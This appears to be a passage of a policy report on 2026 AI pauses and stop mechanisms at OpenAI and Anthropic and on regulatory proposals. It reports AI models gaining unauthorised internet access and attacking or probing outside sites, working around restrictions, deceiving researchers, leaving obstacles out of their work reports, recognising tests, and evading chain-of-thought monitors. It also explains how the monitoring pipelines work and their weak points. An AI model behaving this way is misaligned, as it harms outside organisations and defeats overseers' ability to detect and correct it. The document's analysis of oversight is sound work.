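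Once OpenAI understood the incident, it stopped running its most capable models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case to decide what could resume. The company has said the cost and the delay to its research were great.

OpenAI had also paused staff access to a model designed to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), limited use inside the company had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. Researchers used these failures to develop new tests. This was a sensible use of a trial period, but the missed failures also showed that passing the existing tests was weak evidence that a model was safe to use.

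### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

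The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this level out. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

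OpenAI paused because it could not show that Astra was below the Critical level. It could reasonably have waited longer, since the result was preliminary, or demanded proof that the model was Critical before pausing. Its decision put the burden of proof on the case for continuing.

But the pause was narrower than the framework appears to require. For a model at the Critical level, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls. It could reasonably argue that Astra was not yet known to be Critical, and that work meeting the standards could continue while it was still specifying them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise describes the framework as requiring a slowdown until the right safeguards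 are in place. Under a stricter reading, OpenAI would have stopped all development of Astra until the standards were finished, but OpenAI itself decided which reading to follow.

The 2025 framework contained a stop condition for this situation but no standards for restarting. OpenAI therefore had to write the standards while an important model, Astra, was on hold. The people who wrote them had just learned a good deal about the danger, which probably made the standards better, but they also knew which requirements would delay Astra the most.

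OpenAI announced two larger measures on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company had not paused all research, training or products, according to its *Pacing our model development*. Anthropic, a close rival, said during this period that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

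### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

In the same announcement, OpenAI described a new rule for its research staff. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within thirty minutes that the alarm is false.

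OpenAI's rule requires a pause when there is doubt, which rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. NASA, by contrast, launched Challenger despite doubts about its boosters. The rule's deadline also guards against a long delay like the one at Chevron's refinery.

OpenAI aims to send the alert within thirty minutes of its system detecting the activity, and the teams then have another thirty, so the response could take an hour. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 in that time. A rocket's computer reacts within milliseconds because nobody could fix the damage afterwards, and the damage may also be impossible to fix once an agent has entered someone else's network. For customers using Astra, OpenAI planned monitoring that stops suspicious activity automatically. It could also pause its researchers' work automatically and let it resume once someone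 shows that the alarm was false.

The rule also relies on people who may want the work to continue, since the research team is among those paged. OpenAI has not explained who decides if the three teams disagree. The word "conclusively" sets a demanding standard, but the staff decide what meets it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure more firmly, as requiring the teams to pause a training run immediately if they can't settle the question in time.

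Several stages of detection should keep false alarms down. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, ten of them dangerous, and the first detectors flag all ten along with 1% of the safe ones, or about 10,000. If the investigators then clear 99.9% of those safe tasks and none of the dangerous ones, staff will receive about ten true alarms and ten false ones. They are far more likely to take these alarms seriously than if 999 in every thousand were false, as would happen without the investigators.

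However, both stages could miss the same danger. The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Fortune notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acts as it does. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

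OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference (the computing used to run models) that it covers. If a developer spends $100 million on computing and monitors $40 million of inference, monitoring adds about $8 million, or 8% of the total. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this extra cost.

Paying for monitoring continuously has an advantage in the payoff model, because it doesn't penalise anyone for a particular stop. Pausing a large run can, because expensive computers may stand idle. If the teams often can't settle a false alarm within thirty minutes, the pauses will accumulate, and researchers will have a reason to ask for less sensitive detectors. To find out whether the rule is working, OpenAI would need to count the alarms, the pauses and the changes to the detectors' settings.

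### The evidence for resuming

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, three weeks after it announced that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

The company published some of its evidence. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

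This is a large improvement, and OpenAI was right to test for the behaviour that had caused the trouble. But a model that never cheats in 100 tests could still cheat about 3% of the time, and OpenAI did not say in its post how many tests it ran. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI released in September, was highly aware of when it was being evaluated.

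As well as relying on Astra's good behaviour, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet, encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In its safety report on the released model, OpenAI also described a behavioural test that can block a model's use inside the company. This gives OpenAI a chance to stop before its own staff rely on a model, not only before customers do.

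### The September pause

OpenAI paused its most advanced training again within a month of restarting the large run. On Friday 25 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer, and hours later it announced the pause. In one case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that no non-public information appeared to have got out. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

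OpenAI later gave a different reason for this pause. In October, Reuters reported that the company had stopped because an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access through a configuration error (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The report dates that event to 2 September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it would have begun around 20 September. If both dates are right, OpenAI took more than two weeks to discover the event or act on it, and several more days to announce the pause.

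When work resumed on 1 October, OpenAI barred internet access for the training of its most capable models. If the barrier holds, this is a stronger safeguard than a promise to watch the models more closely, because it limits the damage even when nobody notices a model misbehaving. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

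### The model that did not meet the bar

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model was more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Beaumont calls the decision a delay and Gangwar calls it a cancellation, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports only that OpenAI chose not to release the model.

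Of all OpenAI's stops, this one is the best evidence that testing can hold back a product, because the company acted before customers had the model. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by stopping. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it lost an improvement but kept its place in the market. Its executives and others in the industry were due to meet President Trump the next day to discuss AI, which may have made a cautious decision more attractive. These circumstances don't make the decision wrong, but they leave open what OpenAI would do if a rival were ahead and it had nothing else to sell.

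Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller companion model (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behaved as intended, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and released the model, which was the first of its releases to meet its High threshold for speeding up AI research.

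The new Astra can hide its intentions from monitoring, so it may never set off the alarm that the thirty-minute rule depends on. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, if it has any now. He grants that monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

The bar could also move down gradually. If OpenAI mainly asks whether a new model is about as safe as the last one it released, a series of small declines could pass unnoticed. NASA similarly judged each damaged O-ring against the damage it had already accepted. The comparisons with GPT-6 Astra don't prove that OpenAI decided this way, and comparing a model with an earlier one is useful in itself. But OpenAI gave no figure for the bar when it held back GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 cleared the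 same one. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores suggest that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

### Anthropic's suspension

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company.

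On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

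The suspension was broad for incidents that had apparently done little damage. It removed a whole type of access instead of trying to decide which tests were safe. The company could still train and sell its models, so the suspension cost far less than a general pause would have. It also made the evaluations less realistic, because a model that will browse the web for customers may behave differently on an imitation web.

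Anthropic was slow to notice at least one of the cases. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". OpenAI took about as long to understand the traffic it saw in May, and a company that takes two months to recognise an incident can't rely on incidents to decide when to stop.

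### Dismissals and resignations

OpenAI announced on 9 October, eight days after it resumed training, that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

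Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company that builds dangerous systems needs to protect some information, and safety staff can break the rules that protect it. But the dismissals could make future stops less likely even if they were justified. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who gets an alarm at night has thirty minutes to decide whether to pause an expensive run, and may be less willing to pause it if he believes that colleagues lost their jobs for raising problems. In the payoff model, that belief increases the personal penalty for stopping.

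In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the developers were "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Its record that autumn supports the claim about slowing down.

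Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, shares some of Coxon's fears but stayed. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. He considers current models low-risk, so he can hold these views without believing that Anthropic should already have stopped.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to follow those who had left. Resignations can warn the public and make it harder for a developer to hire. They also remove people who might have noticed a problem or insisted on a pause, and a rule like OpenAI's relies on having such people at the company. How much is lost depends on whether managers were listening to them.

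### A name, a date, a number and a used stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for any organisation that claims it can stop a dangerous AI system. To pass, the organisation must name the person who decides, give the date when the arrangement took effect, publish a number that others can check, and show that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation.

OpenAI clearly passes the last part, because it has used its stops repeatedly. It also does fairly well on dates. Its restart dates, 28 August and 1 October, are public, but it is unclear when the September pause began.

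OpenAI does worse at naming who made the decisions. Its posts on the August pauses and the release of Astra used "we" throughout and did not identify who had ordered a pause or approved a restart. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1, but she may not have made it. As chief executive, Sam Altman is formally answerable for these decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a name attached to each decision before anyone acts on it, and a record of who objected and what happened to the objection.

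The numbers OpenAI has published, including the two-week pause, the thirty-minute limit and the 20% monitoring overhead, show how long a stop lasted or how much overhead a safeguard adds. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more interested in how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, because that count would show whether objections matter before a stop becomes necessary. It would also be harder to manipulate than a count of stops, which a company could raise by pausing unimportant work.

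Naming people has a drawback that the paper partly acknowledges. An official who expects blame for every bad outcome may refuse reasonable risks or have a subordinate sign instead. The paper therefore proposes judging the decision by the evidence available at the time and keeping objectors' names from the public. Anthropic's scaling officer is named, which meets the requirement but does not make him independent of the research.

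### Thresholds or incidents

Most of the year's stops followed something that had already gone wrong.

| What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's work with code and internet tools, July | The Hugging Face incident |
| Staff access to OpenAI's long-running model, by July | Failures during internal use |
| Two weeks of OpenAI's training, and its largest run | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
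| Astra work below the new security standard, August | The Critical threshold |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September | Unauthorised internet access, and possibly the reports about government websites |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Tests before release |
| Live internet access in Anthropic's evaluations, October | Unintended actions on real websites |

Only one of these stops had a capability threshold as its sole stated reason, and that stop was partial. It also came within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, which Altman still called "the most severe event we've seen" in late September. After such an event, managers have more to fear from a second disaster and less from an unnecessary pause. OpenAI might have treated the same test results more leniently in a year without such an incident.

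The threshold seems to have helped OpenAI act faster. The company announced restrictions on Astra the day after its staff concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level, whereas nobody understood the traffic in May for about two months. This comparison somewhat overstates the threshold's effect, because test results are easier to interpret than unexplained traffic. But people have less to argue about if they have agreed in advance which results should worry them.

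The Hugging Face incident exposed a different weakness. OpenAI's thresholds measured what a model could do, but not directly whether it would ignore its instructions. A less capable model that ignores its instructions can cause more trouble than a more capable one that stays within its limits. Astra was not involved in the incident, and OpenAI had rated its previous models High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The worst event OpenAI has reported therefore seems to have happened below the level at which its framework calls for a halt.

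The thirty-minute rule is meant to cover that gap by making a model's behaviour a stop condition. Staff should no longer need to wait for an attack on another company, or for a test score to reach Critical, before pausing work. The rule will be useful only if the monitors can still detect the behaviour and the people they page are willing to act.

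## What regulators and outside evaluators can stop

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses that they could end whenever they chose, because nobody outside the companies had ordered them to pause. A regulator can take that choice away, but only if it is willing to act. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and had drafted an order to do so, but it let the reactor keep running.

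### The Davis-Besse shutdown order

In reactors like Davis-Besse, the control rods pass through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack spread around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle and let the cooling water escape. In August 2001 the Commission told the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. According to a critical account published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, every other American plant of the same kind had already found cracks.

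The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March. On 21 November the Commission's staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by the end of December. Eight days later, the official in charge agreed to let it run until 16 February if the owner took extra precautions.

On 7 March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. GAO (2004), the auditing arm of Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

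The Commission's inspector general concluded that officials had "strong justification" for ordering an early shutdown, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. He found that the delay in shutting down the plant was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. The agency had a formal goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated, so its own staff had a reason to avoid ordering a shutdown that might prove unnecessary.

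He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal test was whether they had reasonable assurance of safety. When asked why 31 December was any safer than 1 January, the staff could not say, because they had picked the date to give plants five months to prepare. Almost any deadline is open to this argument, since one more day adds little risk.

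Meserve (2003), the Commission's chairman, replied that four of the inspector general's five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The Commission had always allowed plants to argue for a later date, and its experts had agreed unanimously that the nozzles posed no significant danger before 16 February. The inspection then found cracks of the kind they had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the corrosion, which nobody at the agency had known about. He accepted that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the owner's precautions.

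Meserve is right that the cavity doesn't prove the staff misjudged the cracks. But they had calculated only the danger they knew about, and opening a machine can reveal dangers nobody has thought of. The extra 47 days delayed the discovery of the cavity. The staff also relied on what the owner told them. In 2006 the company that ran the plant agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Commission while arguing for the later date.

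### Evaluators inside the companies

People outside an AI developer may have the power to inspect its models and records, publish what they find, delay a release, or stop the work altogether. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had all four kinds of power over the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Most outsiders at AI companies can only inspect and publish, usually because the company has agreed to it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

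The comparison leaves out that bank supervisors have a legal right to be there and that their agency can restrict what the bank does. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

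Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team had started work under the arrangement. Syzov (2026) reports the terms for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

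These terms address some of Gyges's objections, but six people can follow only a small part of a company that size, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

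Other developers have promised less. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says the White House was considering making the terms binding. The companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but this need not mean letting them see what employees see. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body has since given frontier developers until 31 December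 to hire outside safety auditors.

### What METR concluded and what it could publish

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low but criticised the evidence.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's report relied partly on a staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but accepted it because later tests, including its own, suggested that the model could not do the research.

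The October review examined the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes when the stakes are high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

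This matters for future decisions to stop because a model's limited abilities protect people only until a more capable model is built. If the safeguards and assessment methods don't change, a later report could contain the same reassuring conclusion when it is no longer true.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the review before the new terms applied. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions, but a reviewer who knows the company can block a report may write more cautiously.

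By November METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help rival developers go faster. That is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they can't see, and METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

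On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Outside evaluators are there to expose this sort of disagreement, but METR could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. METR has not yet told Anthropic that a risk is too high for the company to continue, so nobody knows how it would respond.

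### California, New York and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a model.

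Under SB 53, a developer that ignores a stop condition in its published framework can be fined, but it may rewrite the condition if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can also choose what goes into the document the law covers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding about its internal use of models. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

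New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish their safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, which was the closest either state came to a stop power.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who assess or manage critical safety risks for a developer. The developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also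 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The protection doesn't cover most of a developer's staff, and it doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators such as METR. One of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had been in contact with METR. New York relies on its general whistleblower law instead. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

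Whistleblowers help regulators when the owner controls the information they need, which was the problem at Davis-Besse. In the payoff model, legal protection reduces the personal penalty for raising an alarm but can't remove it. An employee may spend two years in court before winning a retaliation case, and colleagues may avoid working with him afterwards.

### What the European Commission can order

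The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving a regulator the power to stop a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can request safeguards. It can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

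For a company with $100 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $3 billion. That is large enough to influence decisions, but a company expecting to earn much more from a model might be tempted to pay it. The procedure may also be slow, because the Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments. At Davis-Besse, negotiation led to a later shutdown date.

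Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop its developer from training it, using it internally or selling it elsewhere. This limits the Commission's power over accidents inside a laboratory. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had released the models involved.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The United States imposed the fastest outside stop so far, although it had no law written for the purpose. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of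 GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal shows that a government can stop the use of a leading model within days and against its developer's wishes, but it is a much weaker example of how to do so. Reactor operators know in advance what will force a shutdown and what will end it, whereas AI developers had no published rule for what would trigger or end a withdrawal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 19-day withdrawal addressed a real danger, and other developers can't learn from it how to avoid a withdrawal themselves.

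Officials had also changed their minds quickly. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recalls that the administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, until April, when Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking abilities. A power that depends on officials' current beliefs can be lost just as quickly if they change their minds again.

### Four proposals for blocking a model

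Congress has been trying to write clearer rules, and its proposals have become stricter. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act that included protections for whistleblowers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good if it kept the clause overriding state laws.

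The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have set stricter requirements for larger developers, including independent audits (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office). According to FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, it would have allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal backing.

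By 4 December two stronger proposals had joined it. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws. None had passed, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor.

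On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had circulated in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

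| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what proof | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The federal government | A finding of danger, with no binding federal safety standards | Release can go ahead unless the government acts |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government, by refusing approval | The developer must obtain approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | The model fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators test it before anyone uses it, even inside the company |
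| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk | Release can go ahead until the court rules |

MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Anthropic's draft puts it on the government. Much would depend on how judges read Anthropic's wording. If experts thought a model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a month, a judge who asked whether there was an imminent risk could block it, but one who asked whether a catastrophe was more likely than not would have to let it go ahead.

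SAFE is the only one of the three bills that directly addresses how fast a developer makes its models more capable. It would let federal officials limit that rate and require minimum human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, its pause over Astra and the release of that model all happened within about five months in 2026.

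In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation that go further than the leaked draft. They include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators as well as the limits on self-improvement. In an earlier reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

### The case against an outside stop

Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved, because an official who can stop any model without giving reasons could use that power to punish a critic or help a favoured rival. The company had asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September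 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation two to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

The risk of abuse is a stronger argument against permanent bans than against short delays. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and banning a model would forgo $10 billion in benefits. The ban is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%. Suppose also that a month's delay costs $100 million and gives testers a 60% chance of finding the danger in time. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds about one in 6,000, a risk sixty times smaller. A law could therefore let officials halt a release for a month on modest evidence, make them publish their reasons, and require them to convince a judge if they want to extend the halt. These rules would limit the damage an official acting in bad faith could do.

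Critics also doubt that regulators can keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, argues that fixed rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he supports a competitive market of independent verifiers. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on such organisations. Independent verifiers could hire specialists more easily than a government department can, but verifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. It would help if the regulator assigned each developer a verifier and paid the verifier from a levy on the industry.

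SAFE would deal with the lack of knowledge by putting government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators may come to see things the company's way, which the FAA's critics believed had happened with Boeing. They may also hope to work for the company later. Rotating evaluators regularly and barring them from moving straight to a developer would reduce both problems, but would make it harder to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more. Even good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer, as METR found in November, so the law would still have to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt.

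The objection about other countries is the hardest to answer. A national regulator can hold every developer in its own market to the same rule, which answers much of Anthropic's complaint that pausing alone only helps less careful rivals. It can also keep foreign models out of that market, but it can't stop a laboratory in China from training one. If the two countries are close, a long halt in the United States might give the lead to a developer that no American official can inspect. A halt of a few weeks would do little harm by comparison. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each government could use it to warn the other about a dangerous model, but neither could order the other to stop.
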